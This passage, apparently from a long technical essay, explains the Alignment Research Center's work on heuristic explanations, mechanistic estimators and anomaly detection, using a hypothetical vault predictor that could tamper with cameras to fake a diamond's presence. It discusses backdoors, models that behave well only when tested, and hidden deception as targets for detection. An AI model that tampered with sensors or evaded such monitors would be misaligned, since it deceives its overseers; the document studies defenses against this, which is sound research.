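although a square can't be negative. If $X$ and $Z$ both move closely with $Y$, they can't be unrelated to each other. A better default for the missing covariance would be $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, which raises the estimate to 0.42. For pairs, one can always repair the problem at a moderate cost in computing time. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues knew no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing every negative estimate by zero would discard the information that went into it, and a simple version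 of this would also mean that the estimate for a sum no longer equals the sum of the estimates.

They list six properties that an estimator should have, including this rule about sums, respect for proofs, and indifference to irrelevant or repeated arguments. Cumulant propagation has all of them except respect for proofs. Strictly speaking, a heuristic explanation is whatever a good estimator would accept as an argument, but they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

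### Measuring how good an explanation is

Even with a working estimator, some explanations would be better than others. Running a circuit on every input will always "explain" why it outputs TRUE, but this only replaces one surprising fact with a long list of them. Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an explanation by how surprising the behaviour remains given that explanation, with a penalty for its length.

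The Alignment Research Center later developed this into surprise accounting, which measures both parts in bits:

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part counts how often the explanation itself "just worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given the explanation. An event of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

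The Center's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, built from AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves that use the same inputs and meet in a final gate. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. If each output were a coin flip, that would be 256 bits of surprise. Successive explanations reduce the total as follows:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
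|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing the OR gate helps a great deal and takes only one bit. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and saves almost nothing overall. But combined with the last pattern, it shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise is left. The best explanation here is a proof, but for a cryptographic hash function we would expect to do no better than treating the output as random.

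For anomaly detection, this measure would help to rule out useless explanations. A table that lists the predictor's output on every trusted night covers the trusted set perfectly but doesn't apply to tomorrow night. It would normally score badly, because each entry takes bits and an account of how the predictor generalizes would take fewer. If the network had memorized its answers, though, the table might be the best explanation available, and the measure would not rule it out. Surprise accounting is still informal, and the Alignment Research Center says that many details are missing. The example works partly because the circuit's structure makes it obvious how many choices each explanation involves.

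Redwood Research's causal scrubbing defines a good explanation differently. A researcher proposes which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes, then replaces internal activations with activations from other inputs that should be interchangeable if the proposal is right. If the network still produces the behaviour, the proposal counts as a good explanation. This method tests an explanation by running the altered network, whereas cumulant propagation derives an estimate from the weights. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center thought causal scrubbing could play the same role in its plan, and expected it to face similar difficulties.

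### Errors that an estimator cannot foresee

ARC had no estimator, so it looked for further properties an estimator should have, to narrow the search. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

They write $\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)$ for the estimate of a quantity $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$. In their running example, $Y$ is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101},\sqrt{102},\dots,\sqrt{120}$. Without any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is $20\times4.5=90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are computed, the estimate equals the true value, 78. At the start, the expected change in the estimate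 should be zero.

The first formal version of this is iterated estimation. If $\Pi'$ is a part of $\Pi$, then

$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\mid\Pi'\big)=\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi').$$

The estimator's current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would give after more arguments. In the sensor example, the true probability that both sensors read "fine" could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, so the estimate could rise from 0.81 by much more than it could fall. If the estimator has this property, its predicted rises and falls still balance on average.

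The second version, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate should help to predict the error. For any quantities $X$ and $Y$, and any parts $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ of $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\Big(\big(Y-\mathbb{G}(Y\mid\Pi)\big)\cdot\mathbb{G}(X\mid\Pi_1)\;\Big|\;\Pi_2\Big)=0.$$

If this failed, one could improve the estimate of $Y$ by adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$.

Neither property has led to an estimator so far. Both concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so a bad estimator might satisfy them by recognizing such questions and handling them separately. They also give little guidance on what an estimator should do with simple inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a more concrete requirement, that errors should average out over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. For products of Gaussian variables,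 they proved that computing a linear estimator that meets this requirement is #P-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely to exist. For the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, they could meet the requirement by linear regression, but the resulting estimator sometimes gives a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers. They concluded that this approach is unlikely to succeed.

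Christiano and colleagues connect their work to anomaly detection through a new view of explanation. They suggest that a heuristic argument about a neural network can be treated as a model of how its internal activations are distributed. An explanation of the trusted set would then describe how activations vary together on trusted nights, in enough detail to derive how $f$ varies. The detector would check how much of $f$'s value on a new night follows from those relations. Unforeseeable errors matter here because a poor estimator could leave part of the value unexplained even when the mechanism is the usual one, causing a false alarm.

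Late in 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working on the simplest case of this kind. It assumed that covariance propagation accurately predicts how much the model's output varies on the training set, and tried to detect inputs that set off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into the model. But a model of activations may not be the right form for an explanation. The Center has since said that it may need explanations that match no particular probability distribution. The list of covariances that implied that a square was negative is one example, since no real distribution could have those covariances.

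Arguments can also mislead in a way that proofs can't. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and we estimate their sum as 0. Someone then proves that $A=1$, so the estimate rises to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can do this systematically. Christiano and colleagues considered letting two opponents pick arguments in turn, but found sums for which the estimate still goes wrong, because each argument for one side moves it further than an argument for the other. They think the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities, but say it would call the whole project into question if it were general.

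### Estimating rare failures

A good estimator would also work for low probability estimation, ARC's other main application, which doesn't involve normal reasons. If a model fails on one in a billion inputs, testing it on a million inputs will reveal no failures 99.9% of the time.

A heuristic argument can estimate such small probabilities without observing the event, because it multiplies the probabilities of the conditions that produce it. Suppose a failure requires three internal conditions, each of which holds on one input in 1,000. If nobody knows of a relation among them, the estimate is one failure in a billion inputs. If someone then finds that two of the conditions always occur together, the estimate rises to one in a million. Telling a probability of $2^{-256}$ from one of $2^{-512}$ by sampling would take about $2^{256}$ samples, but for many circuits a heuristic argument can do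 it exponentially faster.

The example also shows the risk of overlooking a relation. Until someone notices it, the estimate is a thousand times too low, which makes the system look safer than it is. Searching directly for inputs that cause a failure doesn't carry this risk, but the Alignment Research Center points out that such a search fails in some theoretical cases.

Low probability estimation requires a formal definition of failure, because an estimator can only estimate a quantity that someone has written down. It does not require a trusted set or an account of which mechanism is normal. Failure is easy to define if it means that a program prints a certain word. In the vault, failure means that the diamond is gone while the footage looks perfect, and no formula applied to the footage can detect that. Defining failure there would require an honest reporter, and obtaining one is the original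 problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Anomaly detection uses trusted examples instead of a formal definition.

### Whether every regularity has an explanation

These definitions refer to weights, activations and the distribution of inputs, not to beliefs. A heuristic explanation doesn't require a shared internal variable, such as the $S$ that drove both sensors. The covariance of 0.09 could also be the sum of a hundred small contributions from a hundred unrelated routines, none of which represents whether the diamond is safe. A model that is a patchwork of such routines could therefore still have a good heuristic explanation.

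The method assumes that there is an explanation to find. Christiano and colleagues connect this with the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed in 2023. According to this principle, when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In their terms, every mathematical quantity has some heuristic argument that adequately explains it to the estimator. The Alignment Research Center treats this as a requirement, because its approach can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour of a model has an explanation. A counterexample could therefore be an obstacle to the whole approach.

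For a finite object such as a circuit, the principle is trivially true unless it limits the length of the explanation, because running the circuit on every input always counts as an explanation. Christiano and colleagues proposed a stronger version, in which the total surprise should be roughly no greater than the length of the statement being explained. A statement about a network must include the network's weights, so this version still allows very long explanations. The principle also concerns only whether an explanation exists, and finding one could take far too long.

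The evidence comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. There seemed to be no reason for this, and it apparently took many decades before anyone recognized the heuristic argument that accounts for it. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this kind now have an adequate explanation, even where nobody has a proof. They took a random sample of the number theory problems Wikipedia lists as unsolved and estimated that they could give a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments informally. The best candidate they know of for a counterexample is the consistency of strong systems of axioms, where it is unclear what would count as an explanation.

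Unlike the primes, a trained network has weights that were fitted to data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average. Its example is the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess, which emerges from the rules but which a network might learn from many games. The predictor in the vault might learn how often robbers succeed in the same way. But this explains the weights by their training, and ARC set such explanations aside when it asked for reasons in terms of the weights and the inputs. ARC says that a good notion of explanation should be able to deal with these cases. An explanation could include each fitted number as a free parameter and count the bits needed to specify it toward the explanation's length, but a network that consisted mostly of such numbers would have no explanation much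 shorter than the network itself.

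## Finding an explanation in a trained network

A definition of a good explanation is of little use to a detector unless someone can find explanations that meet it. Until 2025, ARC had no clear way to tell whether it was making progress, because it had a list of properties that an ideal estimator should have but no test that an imperfect one could pass. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes such a test. An estimate derived from a network's weights should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

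### The matching sampling principle

Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, and suppose we want its average output over random inputs $x$. To estimate this by sampling, we run the network on $N$ random inputs and average the results. The estimate's expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 samples typically give an error of about 0.005.

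The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least this well. In its first version, every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ that is not much longer than the weights themselves. The estimator may take about as long as $N=1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and it must satisfy

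$$\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

Nobody has formally defined "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center usually explains it as a rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a function has about a million possible 20-bit inputs, and the only available argument supports an average output of 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known values and leaves the others at 0, which gives $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001. Its estimate may be 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the function always returns 1. The rule guards against mistaking a model that behaves well only when tested for one that always behaves well, though it looks perverse as a way of guessing averages.

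ARC expects such an estimator to perform as well as sampling because a discrepancy too large to be chance should result from some structure. ARC's example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps different gates reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include the resulting correlations. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to specify which bits matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

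As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The explanation has to work for a randomly chosen context:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

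In the vault example, $c$ might be a plan and $x$ everything else about the night. There are too many plans to list an answer for each, so the explanation has to capture something general about how the predictor turns plans into footage.

The conjecture so far is only that an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds that it can be found. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor longer. If explaining a model took as much compute as training it, the total compute would double, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

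Neither version refers to the network's beliefs, but both require less than anomaly detection does. An estimator could get every average right without providing a way to divide an individual output among the mechanisms that produced it. ARC hopes that mechanistic estimates will also help with anomalies, but the inequality tests only how accurate the estimates are.

### Networks with random weights

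In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met this standard for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) whose weights are drawn at random, as they are before training begins. An MLP alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. The researchers estimated the network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running it.

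Their method is a form of cumulant propagation that tracks cumulants up to some maximum order $K$. The difficult step is the activation function $\phi$. If the values entering it are Gaussian, their covariances after the function are

$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_i),\phi(Z_j)]=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,a_k^{(i)}a_k^{(j)}\,\text{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k,$$

where the coefficients $a_k$ depend on $\phi$ and on each neuron's mean and variance. In a network with $n$ neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1/16 at width 256. Later terms are then tiny, and one can stop early. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so stopping early leaves a lasting error.

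Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately, by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. When $K$ is odd, they also track one number that summarizes part of the next order. With both adjustments, the error fell roughly as $1/n^K$, but when they removed both, it stopped falling as the networks got wider. Third-order cumulants at width 256 fill a table of about 17 million entries, but a factorized representation, whose size grows as $n^2$, makes the computation faster by a factor of about $n$.

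For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, they proved that the factorized method reaches a squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The factorized method is therefore faster at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how wide.

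To find out, they tested networks of width 256 with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. They measured the true averages with about 17 billion samples per network. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the factorized methods beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the methods began to lose to sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

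The results on rare outputs bear more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became a probability. Their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using as much compute as 5,695 samples would need. With the same compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities this small. They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

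In 2025 ARC had only a demonstration and a sketch of a proof for random MLPs. It also had methods that competed with sampling on some simpler random problems, including the permanent of a matrix with random $\pm 1$ entries. ARC's earlier attempt to define an estimator through uncorrelated errors had given unacceptable answers for some permanents. The new benchmark has therefore at least produced results where the old criteria did not.

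Mechanistic estimators remain weak on deep networks. In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest for better estimators of random networks. The contest allows any method, including sampling, though ARC expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey by a participant with help from a language model, describes a mechanistic entry that cut the error of the third-order method of Wu and colleagues by 77%. The entry's error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling method that spreads its inputs evenly over many directions.

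That comparison covers only error, and the mechanistic entry did much less arithmetic. But the same team's sampling entry scored about 18 times better under the contest's rules, which give only limited credit for saving computation. The sampling entry used a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers to correct its samples, which reduced its error by 17.6%. So analysing the weights helped even where it couldn't yet replace sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest's second phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

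These networks have random weights and have not been trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes that a random network needs no explanation $\pi$, because it contains no structure for $\pi$ to describe. The successful estimator therefore works without an explanation, but anomaly detection needs one. The estimator's accuracy is also measured as an average over random networks, whereas training selects very unusual weights.

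ARC compares explaining a random network to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the low-order cumulants matter most, but training can make particular high-order relations important. A layer of 256 neurons has about 8.8 billion groups of five, so an estimator would have to be given the ones to track.

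### Small trained networks

ARC has come closest to the inductive step with an MLP that has one very wide hidden layer and in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Ordinary cumulant propagation can fail on this network, so the explanation instead supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates it. The average output then depends on an infinite sum built from those coefficients. In 2025 ARC believed it could learn the coefficients alongside training, but it could compute the sum by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

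The best evidence on fully trained networks comes from analyzing them by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has studied one family the longest. These networks read a sequence of numbers one at a time, update a small set of hidden neurons after each, and then output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, so it only has to find the smaller one. It errs about once in 13,000 inputs. It gives each position a score, and its answer depends on the difference between the two scores. ARC showed that the plane of possible inputs divides into six regions, and that in each of them the difference has the form

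$$\Delta(x_0,x_1)=a_0x_0-a_1x_1,$$

with positive coefficients that vary from region to region. The answer is right whenever $\Delta$ is positive for $x_0>x_1$ and negative for $x_1>x_0$. In four regions, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees this. The other two contain the line $x_0=x_1$, and there the coefficients are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$. The network's dividing line is therefore very slightly tilted, and it errs only on inputs between that line and the correct one. They make up a fraction of about

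$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000},$$

which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

ARC also applied surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in the four easy regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it thinks this is plausibly true here.

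The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. This approach was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less understands the network.

ARC then tried a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could describe five of its 16 hidden neurons. Two together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). The other three combine this with the latest inputs to compute the largest number when one recent input is left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest. ARC also built a network by hand that uses this idea throughout. It has 22 hidden neurons and was right 99% of the time.

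But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the hand-built version. It also couldn't use its partial account to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate that matches sampling on this network. Because the network is tiny by modern standards and everything about the task is formally defined, this is strong evidence that ARC does not yet have a general method for explaining trained networks. It is weaker evidence that no such method exists, since ARC considers hand analysis a warm-up and is looking for an algorithm.

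### What an explanation has to cover

An explanation of a larger network has to accept some facts about the data without explaining them. The tasks above avoid this problem, which Matolcsi regards as the most likely point of failure for ARC's plans. When a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the full explanation involves American history, which can't be recovered from the weights. The explanation should therefore accept the pattern as a brute fact about the data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it will never reveal deception.

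According to Matolcsi, ARC hoped in early 2025 to avoid drawing a line between the two. A search process with a limited budget would explain the most important and easily explained behaviour first. He calls the problem of directing this effort capacity allocation. For example, a model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but no theory that connects them. A search rewarded for unifying facts might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never represented, before it reached anything relevant to deception.

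One proposal was to have a slow but trusted model judge whether each action was catastrophic, and to search only for an explanation of why the answer was almost always no. Matolcsi says ARC had no plan for tracing that judgement back to the relevant parts of the untrusted model. He puts the chance that the ambitious agenda will work at about 0%, while his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%.

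In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied under his post that the plan had changed. ARC had once been willing to treat the value of a chess queen as a brute fact. The researcher conceded that this was worrying, because honesty might then count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, including how much losing its queen lowers a chess network's chance of winning.

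The reply also removes most of the need to allocate effort. A trillion-parameter network would get a single explanation, about as large as the network itself, built during training to make sense of the whole network. An estimator with an adjustable computing budget would use this explanation to answer typical questions. The explanation would leave out the many unstructured details, which the estimator would handle by computing for longer. A very specific question might need its own extra advice.

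The reply relies on simplicity to identify facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes few parameters to state, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. A search for simple facts about the data would therefore miss the second claim and would have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's internal workings.

This answers Matolcsi's worry about where to draw the line, but it requires a much bolder claim. If every regularity in a computational system has an explanation that one can find, then the 432-parameter network has one, and ARC can no longer attribute its failure there to brute facts. The reply presents this as an advantage, describing the new answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the work to assess them.

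### Facts outside the model

A model's success can also depend on things that its weights don't contain. If it runs code, it gets right answers partly because the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or asks people for help, its success also depends on what is on the web and how people behave. Matolcsi recalls ARC saying that the explanation should contain as much knowledge of these things as the model has. He never understood how to reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining what actually happens. An explanation restricted to what the model knows might explain only why the model *expects* to succeed, which would make its beliefs central again.

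He raises a related problem about explanations that appeal to purposes. We can predict that a shop will have food on its shelves without knowing its suppliers, because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. An explanation of the vault will probably need similar steps. But if the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, we would expect them to show one whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture. An explanation that relied mainly on this step could not distinguish the two cases.

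The 2026 reply is that the explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right result. A separate learning process would find these facts by predicting the quantities needed to derive the model's performance. According to the reply, this should capture at least everything the model could have learned from the same data. Researchers would then not need to determine which facts the model believes, but they would still need to decide which facts about the data to include.

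This involves learning from samples, which the rule about mechanistic estimates seemed to forbid. The Alignment Research Center defends the exception by arguing that training has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature in this way. Researchers may therefore measure from samples how often users ask for homework help, but they must still work out from the weights how the model responds. In a simple case where the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, they estimate the centre from samples and then calculate the model's average output over that curve.

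The division is clear for calculators and bell curves, but less clear when the environment contains other agents. In Matolcsi's example, the vault system hires people or builds another AI to do part of the work. Their behaviour may well have been optimized to look good, so samples of it are no safer than samples of the model's behaviour. According to the reply, a newly built AI might indeed be misaligned, and ARC's methods would not guarantee otherwise, but would only give the first AI better tools for aligning the second.

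### Structure that finished weights may hide

It may also be impossible to recover the explanation from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient algorithm can extract more from its code than its inputs and outputs reveal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that if someone obfuscated a model's weights in this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like this, but ARC doesn't want its methods to rely on the assumption that it never does.

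ARC proposes watching the network as it trains and recording each piece of structure as it forms. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle allows this, because the explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm and has access to every random choice. ARC illustrates the advantage with a training process that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The finished weights may contain no structure that explains the high average, but an observer of the training process could record that the search selected for it.

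The estimator may have no efficient way to check this record, so it would have to use the record unverified. ARC accepts this, reasoning that the conjecture guarantees accuracy on average over training runs whether or not anyone can verify the explanation. If explanations had to be verifiable, ARC would multiply the time allowed to the estimator by the number of parameters, which would be impractical for a large model.

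A full record of training contains everything that determined the weights, but someone still has to turn it into a usable explanation. ARC's leading idea is compression, where the explanation would describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. Methods for random networks would then apply again. ARC doubts that this works in its present form, because a network might begin by putting its own weights through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The important structure could then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

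The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls many of these ideas half-baked because ARC has no non-trivial example that it fully understands. It adds that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

A language model spends much of its training learning to predict text, long before anyone teaches it a task such as guarding a vault. ARC would have to build a general explanation of the model's success at prediction during that stage, then adapt it to each later task. Matolcsi points out that a company might ask for help with a model whose initial training had finished years before. As he understands ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

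### One mechanism or many

The small networks that ARC managed to explain show how much the computation behind a single behaviour can vary. The 10-parameter network has one task and two hidden neurons, but the explanation of its accuracy has to treat six regions as separate cases, with different coefficients in each. It is unclear whether these cases should count as separate mechanisms, since the same weights produce all of them.

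The 432-parameter network contains something closer to a shared internal variable. Two neurons track the largest number so far, and three others use the result. But these five are less than a third of the hidden neurons, and a running maximum is much less than a model of the world. The unexplained part of the network could combine the running maximum with several unrelated shortcuts.

Studies of language models have found similar mixtures. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) identified the parts of several language models that matter for simple arithmetic by altering components and observing the effect on the answer. Many of the important neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the probability of answers that fit it. Together they produce the correct answer, though no single neuron or general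 procedure computes it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reporter trained on such answers could therefore be wrong about the mechanism even when the arithmetic is right.

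The same study also found that when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same internal features across all three languages to represent smallness and the idea of an opposite, then added features specific to each language. The researchers' methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples don't show how common either pattern is.

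Neither pattern shows whether a model has a single world model. A model can add numbers along parallel pathways and still keep one consistent account of where the diamond is, because addition doesn't require such an account. It can also reuse a feature for smallness in three languages while using unrelated routines to forecast what different cameras will show. A more direct test would change a candidate variable for the diamond's presence and check whether all the forecasts that should depend on it change together, though a positive result would show only that the forecasts share an internal variable.

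The arithmetic results matter more for anomaly detection than the sharing does, because when a behaviour arises from many partial rules, a harmless input can trigger a new combination of them and set off a false alarm.

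## Splitting an explanation into reasons and setting the threshold

When many partial rules produce a behaviour, a detector can't compare a new output with a single reason for that behaviour. Christiano allowed for this in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal for anomaly detection, writing that an explanation "need not be a single monolithic story", especially if the model is messy and full of heuristics. A thousand heuristics might lead the vault's predictor to forecast that the picture of the diamond won't change. The explanation may also include tampering, so the detector starts with a list of mechanisms that aren't marked as good or bad.

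### Leaving out reasons without knowing which are bad

Christiano begins with a simplified case in which each good-looking night has exactly one of $N$ reasons. Let $s_k$ be the share of good-looking trusted nights with reason $k$, so that the shares add up to 1. People can't say which reasons are bad, but if they prepared the trusted set carefully, they may be confident that the bad reasons together have a share below some small number $\varepsilon$. If robbers swapped the diamond on 5 of 800 good-looking nights, the bad share is 0.00625, however many other nights the set contains, because only good-looking nights are counted.

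Any set of reasons whose shares add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$ could then be the complete set of good ones, and Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". When the footage looks good on a new night $x$, the detector searches the plausibly good sets for the one that explains the least of tonight's result:

$$\text{score}(x)=\min_{S:\ \sum_{k\in S}s_k\,\ge\,1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k\in S}a_k(x)$$

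Here $a_k(x)$ is the fraction of tonight's good appearance that reason $k$ explains. The detector flags the night if the score is low. For heuristic explanations in general, sub-explanations replace sets of reasons. A sub-explanation keeps only some of the mechanisms in an explanation, and it is plausibly good if it still explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set.

Taking the minimum makes the score a cautious estimate. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than the total bad share, the set of all good reasons is plausibly good, so the score can't exceed the fraction that good reasons explain. The score is zero if tampering explains everything about tonight's picture, or if the picture arises in some way that the explanation doesn't contain.

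A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post worried that one explanation might fit both the trusted nights and a theft. Christiano replied that this does no harm as long as some other sub-explanation fits the trusted nights but not the theft. He added that finding an explanation, and then finding a sub-explanation that fails on tonight's input, are both problems in NP, so a program can quickly check a proposed answer even if finding one is slow. In the simplified case, the detector leaves out the reasons that matter most tonight while keeping their total share within $\varepsilon$. This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which good approximate methods exist.

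### Four reasons and a thousand

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the trusted set contains 10,000 nights that look good. The predictor has one routine for empty rooms, another for rooms with guards and a third for flickering lights. On 50 of the nights, robbers tampered with the camera and nobody noticed.

| Reason for the good-looking forecast | Trusted nights | Share | May the detector leave it out? | Score of a new night with this reason |
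|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Empty-room routine | 5,000 | 0.50 | No | 1 |
| Guard routine | 3,000 | 0.30 | No | 1 |
| Flicker routine | 1,950 | 0.195 | No | 1 |
| Tampering | 50 | 0.005 | Yes | 0 |

The detector may leave out reasons whose shares add up to at most 0.01, and tampering is the only reason that rare. It therefore flags only tampering, even though nobody has labelled any night as tampered.

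Now suppose that nobody has tampered with anything and that the predictor has 1,000 good heuristics, each the reason for the prediction on ten of the 10,000 nights. Each heuristic has a share of 0.001, so the detector may leave out any ten. It can always leave out the one at work tonight, which makes the score zero. The detector therefore flags every night, even an exact repeat of a trusted one.

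This is possible because the detector chooses a new set each night. Every plausibly good set covers at least 99% of the trusted nights, but 100 sets that each omit a different ten heuristics together omit all 1,000. In general, if $M$ plausibly good sets are enough to catch every night that the detector flags, it flags at most a share $M\varepsilon$ of ordinary nights. $M$ is 1 in the vault with four reasons and 100 in the vault with a thousand. Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations to avoid false alarms as one of the unsolved problems in his plan.

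When each night has one reason, a good heuristic is safe from false alarms only if its share is larger than $\varepsilon$. The score is sure to be cautious only if $\varepsilon$ is at least the total bad share. Both conditions hold when

$$\sum_{k\ \text{bad}}s_k\ \le\ \varepsilon\ <\ \min_{k\ \text{good}}s_k.$$

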